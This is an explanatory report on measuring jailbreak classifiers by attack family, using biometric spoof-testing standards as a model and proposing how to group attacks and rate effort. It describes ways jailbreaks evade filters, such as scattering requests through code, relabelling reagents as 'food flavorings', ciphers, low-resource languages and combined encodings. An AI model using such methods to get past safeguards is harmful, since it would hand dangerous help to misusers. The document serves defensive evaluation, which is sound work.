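# Reporting jailbreak classifier performance by attack family

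## What a block rate measures and what it can hide

A misuse classifier is a filter that tries to stop people from getting dangerous help from an AI model, such as instructions for growing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. It is usually a smaller AI system than the model it guards. When it flags a request or an answer, the service refuses or passes the request to a weaker model. The AI company Anthropic, for instance, sends flagged biology questions from its Fable 5 model to the less capable Opus 5 (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model give the forbidden help anyway. Developers often summarize a classifier's resistance to jailbreaks with its block rate, which is the share of all attack attempts in a test that the classifier stops.

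Release decisions now depend on such measurements. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A single block rate is a weak measure of whether classifiers meet such a standard, because it averages over attacks that may have very little in common.

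### Where the classifier sits

A classifier can check the prompt before the model receives it, the answer as the model generates it, both together, or the model's internal computations. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys published jailbreak "guardrails", its term for external filters of this kind, and sorts them along six dimensions.

| Dimension | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Stage | before, during or after the model's processing |
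| Method | fixed rules, a trained classifier or statistical test, or a language model acting as judge |
| Unit examined | single tokens (word fragments), a whole prompt or answer, or a whole conversation |
| Reactivity | static (inspects the text as it stands) or dynamic (alters the input to break the attack) |
| Access | needs the model's internals, or only its text |
| Explainability | gives grounds for its verdict, or only the verdict |

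Checking only the prompt takes little computation and can stop an attack before the model starts processing it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt classifier that outputs a safety signal and lets the application decide how to respond. Anthropic researchers also concentrated on prompt classifiers in one study because of computing costs, since input makes up the vast majority of the text a model processes. But an attacker can scatter a harmful request through an innocent-looking prompt, for example as fragments in a long piece of code, and have the model reassemble it.

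Checking the answer alone has the opposite weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers (people who attack a system on its developer's behalf) got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless to a filter that couldn't see the prompt. The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of separate filters, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is less than half the first, though it is uncertain because it rests on only 2 vulnerabilities. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

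An activation probe needs less compute. It is a very small classifier that uses numbers the guarded model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a probe monitors all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the two scores together determine whether it is blocked. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design but monitors only inputs. So "the classifier" in a published result may be several components in different places, and its block rate measures how they perform together.

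### Kinds of jailbreak

Wang and colleagues divide jailbreaks into five broad kinds:

- Manual jailbreaks are prompts that people write by hand and often share online.
- Optimization-based attacks use a search algorithm to revise a prompt over and over until it works, which sometimes leaves a string of gibberish in it.
- Generation-based attacks give the writing and revising to a second language model.
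- Implicit attacks disguise the request through ciphers, substituted words, rarely supported languages or harmless-looking pieces.
- Multi-turn attacks work up to the harmful request over a conversation.

An attack family is narrower than any of these. It is a set of jailbreaks made with the same method and applied to different harmful requests.

Filters tend to work well against the attacks they were designed for. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, so it suits gibberish. In the survey's tests, it caught 38% of attacks from GCG, an optimization method that produces gibberish suffixes, and none from the other eight methods.

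### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a prompt is flagged. *When Benchmarks Lie* describes a simple case in which a small open model processes the prompt, a logistic regression scores the model's activations, and the prompt is classified as malicious if the score exceeds 0.5.

A classifier's block rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its miss rate is the share it doesn't. Its false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but adds false alarms, so neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate means much without the other. For example, a classifier that flags every request has a block rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%.

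For this reason, a careful tester states the operating point, which is the threshold used and the false-alarm rate it produces. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, before comparing them. Their final system refused 0.05% of real traffic over a month. By contrast, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. After Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it in August 2026, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

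A block rate also depends on what the tester counts as a miss. Wang and colleagues separate two figures. The "pass guardrail rate" is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, which is the miss rate. The "attack success rate" is the share that also draws a harmful answer from the model behind it. In one of their test runs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, had no guardrail, so every attack reached it, but only about 16% succeeded if every prompt counts equally. A tester who counted each failed attack as a block would report a block rate of about 84% with no classifier in place. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that act in an environment, with one rate for instructions that pass the guardrail and another for harm that actually follows.

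Judging whether an answer is harmful introduces its own errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating an unchanged harmful request succeeded 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model graded the answers. A classifier's miss rate avoids some of these errors because it only depends on whether the classifier flagged each attack, but the tester must still be sure that each attack was real.

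### The pooled figure and its weights

Suppose a test contains several attack families. Write w_f for family f's share of the test prompts and m_f for its miss rate. The classifier stops a fraction 1 − m_f of that family, so over the whole test the block rate is

B = Σ w_f (1 − m_f)

The miss rates describe the classifier at its operating point, but the evaluator sets the weights through the makeup of the test set, either deliberately or by using whatever prompts were at hand.

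Suppose a test contains 1,000 attack prompts. Of these, 950 come from known families, which have examples or close variants in the data used to train or tune the classifier. The other 50 come from a novel family, which the developer kept out of training, tuning and threshold setting.

| | Prompts | Missed | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known families | 950 | 19 | 2% |
| Novel family | 50 | 45 | 90% |
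| Whole test | 1,000 | 64 | 6.4% |

The block rate is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936, or 93.6%. The classifier looks strong overall even though it misses 90% of attacks that use the novel method.

With the same classifier and threshold, the block rate changes with the mix of attacks in the test. It is 97.1% if the novel family makes up 1% of the test, 80.4% if it makes up 20%, and 54% if it makes up half.

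The pooled figure is also a bad guide to what needs fixing. Suppose the developer can stop 19 more of these attacks. B rises to 95.5% whether those are the last 19 known attacks still getting through or 19 of the novel ones. The novel method still works 90% of the time in the first case, but 52% of the time in the second.

In the survey's tests, Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, missed none of the 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet but all 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. Its miss rate was zero for two of the nine attack methods and at least 94% for five. An evaluator who tested only the internet prompts would have reported a block rate of 100%, but the rate across all nine methods is 40% if each method counts equally and 50% if each prompt does.

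GuardReasoner, a guardrail that reasons step by step before giving a verdict, comes even closer to the worked example. In the version that checks answers, it and the model together stopped about 92% of the survey's attacks, counted by prompt. X-Teaming, a multi-turn method that supplied only 100 of the roughly 2,500 prompts, still succeeded 95% of the time. (The 92% includes attacks that the model refused by itself, so it flatters the guardrail.)

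The proportion of each attack family in a test set often reflects little more than how the set was collected. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the attacks from a red-teaming challenge into families and found that impersonation and fictional scenarios accounted for 51% of the dialogues. That share reflects what the participants liked to try, and a block rate computed on those dialogues would mostly measure how often a classifier blocks role-play.

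A block rate measured against only one attack family can also mislead. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a genetic search, which breeds and mutates prompts, got past a guard in 3% of attempts, while an attack driven by a language model got past it in about 19%. A prompt that primes the model to refuse showed the opposite pattern, failing in 75% of attempts under the genetic search and 7% under the other attack. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per harmful behavior, compared with 24 for the language model. That difference could explain much of the refusal prompt's result, but it cannot explain the guard's, because the attack that got past the guard more often used far fewer tries.

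### Attackers choose the weights

A pooled rate can be reasonable when inputs vary in ordinary ways. Suppose a speech recognizer fails on a rare accent that 5% of its users have. The failure is bad for those users, but it does not cause more people to take up the accent. The developer can therefore estimate the share of users with each accent from traffic, and an average weighted by those shares predicts how often the system will fail.

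Attackers can change the weights by moving to the families the classifier misses more often. If everyone seeking harmful help in the worked example moved to the novel family, the same classifier would stop 10% of their attempts. They wouldn't all need to be skilled, because one person can find a method and others can copy it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks reflects this, in that a technique scores higher if it works on many different tasks and gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public. SecurityWeek quotes the company as expecting adversaries, including those who could profit from cyberattacks, to be motivated to get around its safeguards.

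A low failure rate per attempt is therefore only limited evidence that a system is secure. The 13 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's older system amount to about one for every 53,000 red-team queries. Four of those 13 jailbreaks got the system to answer all eight of the test's target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They took 27 hours to find on average, but anyone can copy a known method without repeating the search. Similarly, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the system blocked 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have got past the model's own training. A public contest to break it still produced one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many harmful queries.

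In June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for all users, and access returned about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on routine coding. That block rate is useful, but it covers only one attack family, which the developer now knows, and doesn't estimate how often the classifier would block the next technique.

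A high miss rate in one family does not necessarily mean much danger, however. Anthropic judged the Amazon finding minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A method may also be too expensive for most attackers to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks models by the cost of a reliable jailbreak. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

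These are good reasons to record effort and harm alongside each family's miss rate. They don't justify the pooled figure, which also omits that information. A block rate is still modestly useful for comparing two versions of a classifier on the same fixed test at the same false-alarm rate, though a gain in a large family can hide a loss in a small one. Laboratories that test fingerprint and face scanners against spoofing are stricter and rate each type of attack separately.

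## How biometric testing reports spoofing attacks

The international standard for those laboratory tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 2017. The current edition is *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). The standard covers presentation attacks, which are attempts to fool a biometric sensor, for example with a mask or a fake fingerprint. A detector for these attacks makes the same two kinds of error as a misuse classifier: it accepts some attacks as genuine, and it flags some genuine users as attackers.

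### Species and error rates

The standard sorts spoofing objects by how people make them. For example, 50 fake fingerprints cast from the same gelatin recipe, each with a different person's ridge pattern, form one attack instrument species. If all 50 had the same pattern, they would be a series instead.

An attack family is similar to a species, where the jailbreak method corresponds to the recipe and the harmful request corresponds to the fingerprint. A role-play template filled with 100 different harmful requests resembles a species, while 100 rewordings of the template around a single request resemble a series. A tester who tries only one request learns whether the method works for that request, which may be unusually easy or hard to disguise.

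The standard's main error rates also have close counterparts.

| Biometric term | Meaning | Jailbreak counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | Share of attacks of one species that the detector accepts as genuine | Miss rate of one family |
| APCER at a given attack potential | APCER of the most successful species within that level of attacker capability | Worst-family miss rate within a stated effort level |
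| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | Share of genuine presentations that the detector flags as attacks | False-alarm rate |
| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | Share of attacks of one species that get past the whole system, including the check that the face or finger matches the owner's | Attack success rate |

Attack potential is a measure of what an attacker can do, given their knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation.

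APCER is a rate for one species by definition, so a laboratory that pools ten species and calls the result an APCER has calculated something else. To summarize several species, the standard takes the maximum. If a_s is the APCER of species s, then

APCER at attack potential L = max a_s, over the tested species within L

The overall miss rate is a weighted average of the rates for each species. If the measured rates hold, it cannot exceed this maximum for any mix of the tested species, including the mix attackers would choose.

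ISO/IEC's general rule is that species "are analysed/rated separately", because nobody can draw a representative sample of spoofs. To measure how often a scanner confuses two people, a laboratory can recruit volunteers who resemble the scanner's users, and it can expect a similar error rate from a second such group. But anyone can invent a new spoof. With fingerprints, small differences in a material's age, thickness, moisture or mixture can change the detector's output, and the standard estimates that testers could define tens of thousands of species from current materials. A proper statistical analysis would need hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its error rates still wouldn't apply to a new material.

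### The ten-species example

The standard illustrates the problem with two imaginary systems. A tester tries ten species on each, with 100 presentations per species.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate, species 1 to 9 | 100% | 85% |
| Detection rate, species 10 | 0% | 85% |
| Overall detection rate | 90% | 85% |
| Highest APCER | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has the better overall figure but is worse in a security analysis, because attackers who learn about species 10 can get past it every time. System 2 stops 85% of attempts, whichever species attackers use.

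The overall figures depend on the share of attacks that use species 10, p. System 1 misses a fraction p of all attacks, and System 2 misses 15% whatever p is, so System 1 is better only when p is below 15%. In the test p is 10%, which puts System 1 ahead. An attacker who knows about the weakness will use only species 10, making p 100%.

System 1 is the better choice if something other than the detector keeps attackers from using species 10, because it stops all the remaining attacks while System 2 lets 15% through. For instance, a guard standing beside a face scanner would probably notice a full-head rubber mask, so the scanner would not need to detect it.

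System 2 isn't very secure either. If attempts are independent, an attacker with five tries has about a 56% chance (1 − 0.85⁵) of getting past it. The example shows which system is worse, but not whether either is good enough.

### NIST's face test

Real detectors can be as uneven as System 1. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers. The algorithms analyzed stored photos and videos, without special cameras or interaction with the person. The test set had about 20,000 attacks in nine categories and about 21,000 genuine presentations.

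NIST ran two versions of the test. In impersonation, the attacker tries to pass as a particular person, and in evasion, the attacker tries to avoid recognition. For one of its two main measures, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm flagged 1% of genuine images, then measured the miss rate separately for each attack type. The table gives the lowest miss rate any algorithm achieved on still images. Some attack types are identified only by number because NIST chose not to name those that few developers could detect.

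| Attack type | Impersonation | Evasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Type 2 | not tested | 12% |
| Type 3, flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Type 5 | not tested | 0% |
| Type 6, protective face mask | not tested | 0% |
| Type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Type 8, printed photo or photo on a screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| Type 8, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Type 9 | not tested | 5.2% |

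Even the best algorithm for Type 4 evasion missed 62% of those attacks, while the best ones for Types 5 and 6 missed none.

The table also overstates how well any single product performs, because the best algorithm changes from row to row. The algorithm kakao-001 had the lowest miss rate on four of the nine evasion types, but it missed 57% of silicone masks and 82% of Type 4. In the impersonation test, alice-001 missed none of the photo attacks, 1% of silicone masks and 11% of Type 7, but 56% of Type 4. Pooling those four types in proportion to NIST's image counts gives alice-001 a miss rate of about 12%, or a block rate of 88%, even though it missed more than half of the Type 4 attacks.

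For its other measure, NIST sets the threshold so that an algorithm misses only 1% of a given attack type, then counts the false alarms. For photo attacks in the impersonation test, the best algorithm flagged 0.01% of genuine images. For Type 4 attacks, the best algorithm flagged 20%, so a bank that wanted to catch 99% of those attacks would have to turn away one genuine customer in five.

Small changes within one attack type also affected miss rates. In the ordinary photo attacks, the edge of the print or tablet and the attacker's hands were usually visible. When a tighter view excluded them, the miss rate of idemia-011 rose from 0% to 2.8% in the impersonation test, and that of aware-002 rose from 8% to 31% in the evasion test. Both algorithms had presumably relied partly on those cues. A laboratory that used only the wider shots would have understated how often these algorithms miss attackers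 who move closer to the camera.

All of the attacks were already public, so developers could have prepared for any of them. The 62% therefore measures failure on a documented attack and can't be used to estimate failure on undocumented ones. The LivDet contests, by contrast, include spoof types that the entrants haven't seen.

### The Homeland Security rally

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) provides a more recent picture with its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, whose spoofing results vendors began announcing in March 2026. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, describes a test with 18 systems, 645 volunteers and several models of smartphone. Twelve "passive" systems judged images that the testers had already collected, and volunteers used six "active" ones from start to finish. The rally sorted attacks by effort:

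- Class A covers printouts and screen replays.
- Class B covers masks and cutout photos.
- Class C covers attacks that need specialized hardware or cost more.

The rally's headline result for each system includes a single, unpooled APCER. According to Incode, another vendor, it is the system's rate for the worst attack subtype in its worst class. A system that missed no attacks in three subtypes and 13% of them in a fourth would therefore get 13%. Incode has an interest in explaining this, since the example appears to be its own result. It came second among the passive systems, and Paravision says the runner-up's rate was about eight times Paravision's 1.7%. But Incode's account fits how DHS ran a predecessor to the rally, in which the department measured the maximum APCER across phones and attack species, as Biometric Update reported in *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*.

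The rally's headline result covers only the attack species that each system handled worst. By that measure, one of twelve passive systems and three of six active systems met the APCER threshold, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Only one system let no attacks through, and it narrowly missed the limit on false alarms. Its vendor's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), gives a false alarm rate (BPCER) of 3.4% on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones, against a limit of 5%.

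The headline figure doesn't show which attacks succeeded. A passive system from Aware blocked every Class C attack but still missed the APCER threshold, so its failures must have come from the cheaper classes (Biometric Update, *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*). In the earlier DHS demonstration, one system made errors on 88% of screen and printout attacks, while the median system made errors on only 2% (Biometric Update, *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*).

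A more expensive attack isn't necessarily harder to detect. A skilled attacker can still use a printout, so a good result against sophisticated attacks is only reassuring if the detector also stops simple ones. Likewise, the developer of a classifier that stops elaborate optimized prompts still needs to test it on the tricks people share online.

### Pass marks for each species

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, bases its pass mark on the error rates for individual species. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) requires a laboratory to choose 14 species, six from Level A and eight from Level B. The laboratory makes a spoof of each species for each of 15 volunteers and presents every spoof ten times, for a total of 150 trials per species. The error rate is IAPAR, so an attack counts as a success only if it gets past the whole system.

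The acceptance limit applies to each species. For the biometric part of a login device, it is 15% at the lower certification levels (at most 22 successes out of 150) and 7% at the higher ones (at most 10). If every miss in the ten-species example led to acceptance, System 1 would fail at all levels, and System 2 would be exactly at the 15% limit.

A January 2018 draft of FIDO's requirements was less strict. It required attack success rates below 20% for five of six Level A species and three of four Level B species, and below 50% for the other species in each level. A product could have passed even if one species in each level succeeded nearly half the time.

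For products that verify a face remotely against an identity document, FIDO limits the success rate of each attack species to 7% and the pooled rate across all species to 4%, which allows 84 successes in 2,100 trials. The 7% limit catches weaknesses to particular species. Without it, all 84 successes could come from a single species, which would then work in 56% of its trials. The pooled limit catches a product that is mediocre against everything, since such a product could let through 10 attacks of every species, or 6.7% overall, and still meet the 7% limit.

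Even with a 7% limit, an attacker who keeps trying can have a higher overall chance of success. FIDO requires remote face verification products to allow no more than five transactions. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed about 30% of the time.

Under FIDO Alliance's procedure, laboratories give the vendor the spoof recipes "well in advance of testing", so a certificate mostly reflects performance on known species, though four of the Level B species must be tailored to the product's technology. Laboratories must also check that each spoof is good enough to work, for example by using it on a scanner with spoof detection turned off. Otherwise, a badly made fake finger would count in the detector's favor. The equivalent check for a jailbreak is to run it on the model with the classifier turned off.

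### How well the comparison fits jailbreaks

The case for separate rates is stronger for jailbreaks than for masks, because jailbreaks are much easier to copy. Even with a good published mask recipe, each attacker has to buy materials, learn the craft and obtain images of a victim's face. With 14 species and 15 volunteers, FIDO's testing requires 210 handmade objects. To reuse a jailbreak template, an attacker only has to paste it and change the request, so attackers can move to a weak family much faster.

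Easy copying also complicates the idea of attack potential. A mask takes a fair amount of effort both to devise and to reproduce, but a single effort rating can't describe a jailbreak that is hard to find and easy to reuse. If a report rates a family as high-effort because the method was hard to discover, it should also state how much effort the method takes to reuse after publication.

The ISO/IEC standard warns that an APCER above zero proves only that the species can succeed. Another tester with more practice or better materials might get a higher rate, and rates measured for one set of spoofs don't carry over to a different set. The standard also cautions that different laboratories may not be able to reproduce each other's results.

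Most of this applies even more to jailbreaks, because software can do the practicing. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of attempts from one attack family. If attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 5% chance of at least one success in 5 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier that blocks a prompt will usually block it again, so the attacker has to vary it, but a search program can also use each failure to improve later attempts and succeed more often than independent attempts would. Providers can respond by suspending accounts that trigger many flags. Still, a miss rate from a fixed list of prompts is best read as the success rate of an attacker who makes little effort to adapt.

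When testers have no model of attacker skill, the standard suggests they assume the worst case, in which attackers always present the best version of each spoof, and then rate the effort that version requires. For jailbreaks, testers would tune each method against the classifier before measuring the miss rate of that method's family.

Biometric practice, however, is a poor guide to how large jailbreak tests should be or how often to run them. Spoof detectors often use extra sensors whose signals are hard to record and replay, so automated testing is often impossible, and 150 trials per species is a lot of work. A slight change to the hardware or software can also make earlier measurements useless. By contrast, a developer can rerun a text classifier on thousands of stored prompts after every update. NIST's test on stored images is a closer model for this than FIDO's, because every algorithm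 faced the same attacks. NIST kept the images on its computers, and jailbreak prompts need similar protection because a developer who obtains them can train on them.

Legitimate users are harder to identify in jailbreak testing than in biometric testing. A biometrics laboratory knows which volunteers are wearing masks, but a student and a would-be poisoner may type the same chemistry question. The jailbreak counterpart of BPCER therefore depends on whose traffic the tester samples and which requests the service's policy forbids, so two developers who both report a 1% false-alarm rate could be measuring quite different things.

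Taking the maximum miss rate across attack families is also less natural for jailbreaks than for spoofs. An attacker whose mask fools a scanner gets the same access as with any other successful spoof. Missed jailbreaks vary in how much they help the attacker, so the family with the highest miss rate might not be the most dangerous.

The exception in the ten-species example, where something else keeps attackers from using the weak species, will rarely apply to chatbots, because they accept text from anywhere, whereas a guard can watch a scanner. The exception might hold for a few narrow families, since a provider could refuse all messages in cipher or strip out invisible characters. But the provider couldn't block role-play or a rarely supported language without turning away many ordinary users.

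In some ways a jailbreak resembles an injection attack more than a mask. In an injection attack, someone bypasses the camera and feeds a fake image or video straight into the software. Identy.io's announcement calls injection the fast-growing threat and cites its "scalability and low barrier to entry". The company sells protection against injection, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but Ngan and colleagues also describe such attacks as a particular concern on personal devices. The standard and NIST's test both exclude injection. FIDO only asks vendors of remote face verification to document their defenses, and the laboratory checks the documentation. Under these three schemes, the rates for each species all come from physical attacks, so they don't measure performance against attacks that take almost no effort to repeat.

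The comparison between biometric and jailbreak testing is weakest for combined attacks. An attacker can put a cipher inside a role-play and spread the result over several messages. Ten methods make 45 possible pairs, and the separate miss rates don't determine how well any pair will work. A classifier that stops 98% of ciphers and 98% of role-plays might stop hardly any prompts that use both. Biometrics has a version of this problem, since the standard counts mixtures of materials among the possible species of fake fingerprint. But someone has to mix, cast and try each new material, while a program can write thousands of combined prompts in an afternoon. A tester also has to decide whether to count a cipher inside a role-play as a cipher, a role-play or a separate family, and that choice changes the reported miss rates.

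## Deciding what counts as one attack family

A family's miss rate depends on which attacks the tester puts in it, so testers should settle the list of families before they run the classifier. Anyone who sorts the attacks afterwards can choose groups that make the result look better, even without meaning to.

### Grouping by method

Biometric testers treat spoofs made from the same recipe as one species, and the same idea works for prompts. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, proposed such a rule for MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The rule groups attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model, regardless of the harm requested, and puts each prompt in exactly one category. An earlier MLCommons benchmark used loose descriptive labels, so its users struggled to say which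 kinds of manipulation a model resisted, and a better score could mean a better model or just a different set of attacks.

Grouping by topic would hide highly successful attack methods, just as pooled block rates do. If a method that gets past the classifier 90% of the time makes up 5% of the prompts on every topic, it adds 4.5 percentage points to each topic's miss rate and doesn't stand out in any of them.

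Topic still matters enough to record. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 jailbreak methods on nine language models. The strongest method overall was LAA, which adds a suffix found by random search to a ready-made template. But against Llama 3.1, LAA did worse on terrorism questions than translating the question into Zulu. Chu and colleagues suspect that the model reacts to particular English phrases, which LAA leaves in place and translation removes.

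A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. State the scope, meaning which requests the service forbids and what the attacker can do (only send text, for example, or also read the model's weights).
2. Collect methods from published research, red-team exercises and the service's own traffic.
3. Write each method as a recipe, which is the list of steps that turn a plain harmful request into the attack. Attacks from the same recipe belong to the same family.
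4. Assign each family to a broader class, such as role-play or encoding.
5. Add plain, undisguised requests as a family of their own, for comparison.
6. Ask a second person to sort a sample of prompts using only the written rule, and rewrite the rule wherever the two sorters disagree.
7. Date the list and freeze it. A method that turns up later goes in as a dated addition.

Each prompt then gets a row, with separate columns for its family, topic, language, number of turns and effort level. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends also recording the attack's code version, its numerical settings, any examples inserted into the prompts and the translation system. Otherwise, two teams can run quite different attacks under the same name.

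Language is hard to classify because translating a prompt into Zulu can be an attack method, but Zulu speakers also write in Zulu. The rule could create a translation family, or it could treat the translated prompt as a plain request and record "Zulu" in the language column. Using the column is tidier because testers can then combine any language with any method, but it only works if they also report miss rates by language. Otherwise the figure for plain requests would hide a failure like Prompt Guard's on Bengali. Multi-turn attacks raise a similar problem. Gradually working up to a request is a method, so it gets a family, while the number of messages goes in a column.

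### Coarse and fine groupings

Suppose a tester has 400 attack prompts:

- 200 use one role-play template with ten different character names, and the classifier misses none.
- 180 use Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and the classifier misses 2.
- 20 use a cipher that the attacker invents and explains in the prompt, and the classifier misses 18.

The tester could group them in at least three ways.

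| Grouping | Families | Highest miss rate | Average of family miss rates | Families with a miss rate of 5% or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play and encoding | 2 | 10% | 5% | 1 of 2 |
| One family per recipe | 3 | 90% | 30% | 2 of 3 |
| Each character name separate | 12 | 90% | 8% | 11 of 12 |

Merging the two encodings hides the failure because 20 misses in 200 prompts looks tolerable. Splitting the role-play template leaves the failure visible but lets the tester claim to cover 12 families and do well on 11.

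A merged family's miss rate is an average of its parts' rates, so merging families never raises the worst-family miss rate and splitting them never lowers it, though very small families can show high rates by chance. This suggests using both levels of the list, reporting the worst miss rate by recipe and counting coverage by broad class, so that a tester gains nothing by merging recipes or increasing their number.

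Combining attack methods into one family can hide large differences in how often a classifier misses them. JailbreakRadar classes MasterKey and AdvPrompter together as "fine-tuning-based" because both use a specially trained model to write the attacks. In its tests, Prompt Guard missed none of the MasterKey prompts but 89% of the AdvPrompter prompts. The average miss rate for the class is about 45%, far from the rate for either method.

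Testers can just as easily split attacks into too many families. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a commercial tool with more than 45 attacks and more than 450 "transforms", which rewrite or re-encode a prompt. Pairing each attack with each transform gives over 20,000 combinations, and a tester could count each one as a separate family.

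Android's rules for testing face unlock set a sensible limit on how finely to divide attacks. Testers may fold a printed photo, change the lighting or tilt the phone to find the version that works best before they measure anything, and all of these variations count as one species. The ten character names are likewise settings, because the recipe has a slot for a name and testers can try several. If prompts with one name turn out to get through far more often, testers should report that name separately and say that they made the split after seeing the results.

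### Effort levels

A worst-family miss rate needs a stated effort level, so each family on the list needs one too. Two axes of Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks relate to effort. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. Ease of weaponization is how little work and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.

An attack may take the first attacker much longer than the next one. In Chu and colleagues' timings, training AdvPrompter and using it on 160 questions took about 22 hours on average, but writing the prompts took only about 40 minutes of that, or 15 seconds per prompt. If someone shares the trained model, the next attacker can skip the training. Attackers who run GCG afresh on each question can't save time this way. GCG took about 36 hours for the same 160 questions, and it needs the target model's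 weights.

The next attacker's effort is usually the more useful of the two for judging a classifier, because most attackers copy existing attacks. A simple scale could have three levels.

| Level | What the next attacker needs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A chat window and a published template or encoding | Base64 |
| 2 | Software that revises prompts automatically, up to a stated number of tries | PAIR, in which one language model rewrites the attack and another scores the results |
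| 3 | The model's weights, or weeks of expert work | GCG |

Level 2 needs a cap on tries because the effort behind an automated attack is otherwise not fixed. Chu and colleagues allowed most automated methods 50 revisions per question. The level also needs a date because a technique can become easier to find. Anthropic gives the lowest discoverability score to a technique that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, but one public post can make either kind available to anyone.

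### Combined attacks

The simplest way to handle a combined attack is to classify it by its main technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* does this for attacks that relied mainly on ready-made optimized text, putting them in a separate "automatic" category outside its seven families. MLCommons allows only one category per prompt, so a combined attack must also be assigned to a single category there.

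Grouping attacks by their main technique can mislead, however. One of the attacks in JailbreakRadar combines Base64 with instructions about the answer's opening and style. Llama Guard 3, another classifier from Meta, missed 23% of the plain Base64 prompts but 55% of the combined ones. A single Base64 family containing equal numbers of each would have a miss rate of 39%. The combined attack also succeeded more often against some models. With no filter, it worked on GPT-4 74% of the time, compared with 49% for Base64 alone.

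*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple labels instead. The benchmark tests AI agents in simulated workplaces, with no separate classifier, but classifier reports can use the same way of describing attacks. It has 22 attack families, each labeled on six axes: where the attack comes from, what it targets, its mechanism, its timing, the harm it aims at and what the attacker knows. A family can have several labels on one axis. "Compliance drift", for instance, combines social engineering with breaking the request into harmless-looking parts. With these labels, a reader can find every family that uses social engineering, whatever else it uses.

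The number 22 also depends on how the attacks are grouped. In the benchmark's full table, the 22 families have only 13 different combinations of mechanism labels. Six families share the same pair, social engineering and a false claim of authority, and differ in things like target, timing or what the attacker knows. A tester who grouped strictly by mechanism would merge those six, while one who cared about timing would keep some of them separate. The real number of combinations may be higher than 13 because the table seems to abridge the labels. "Observation poisoning" applies to one family in the table but six in the text.

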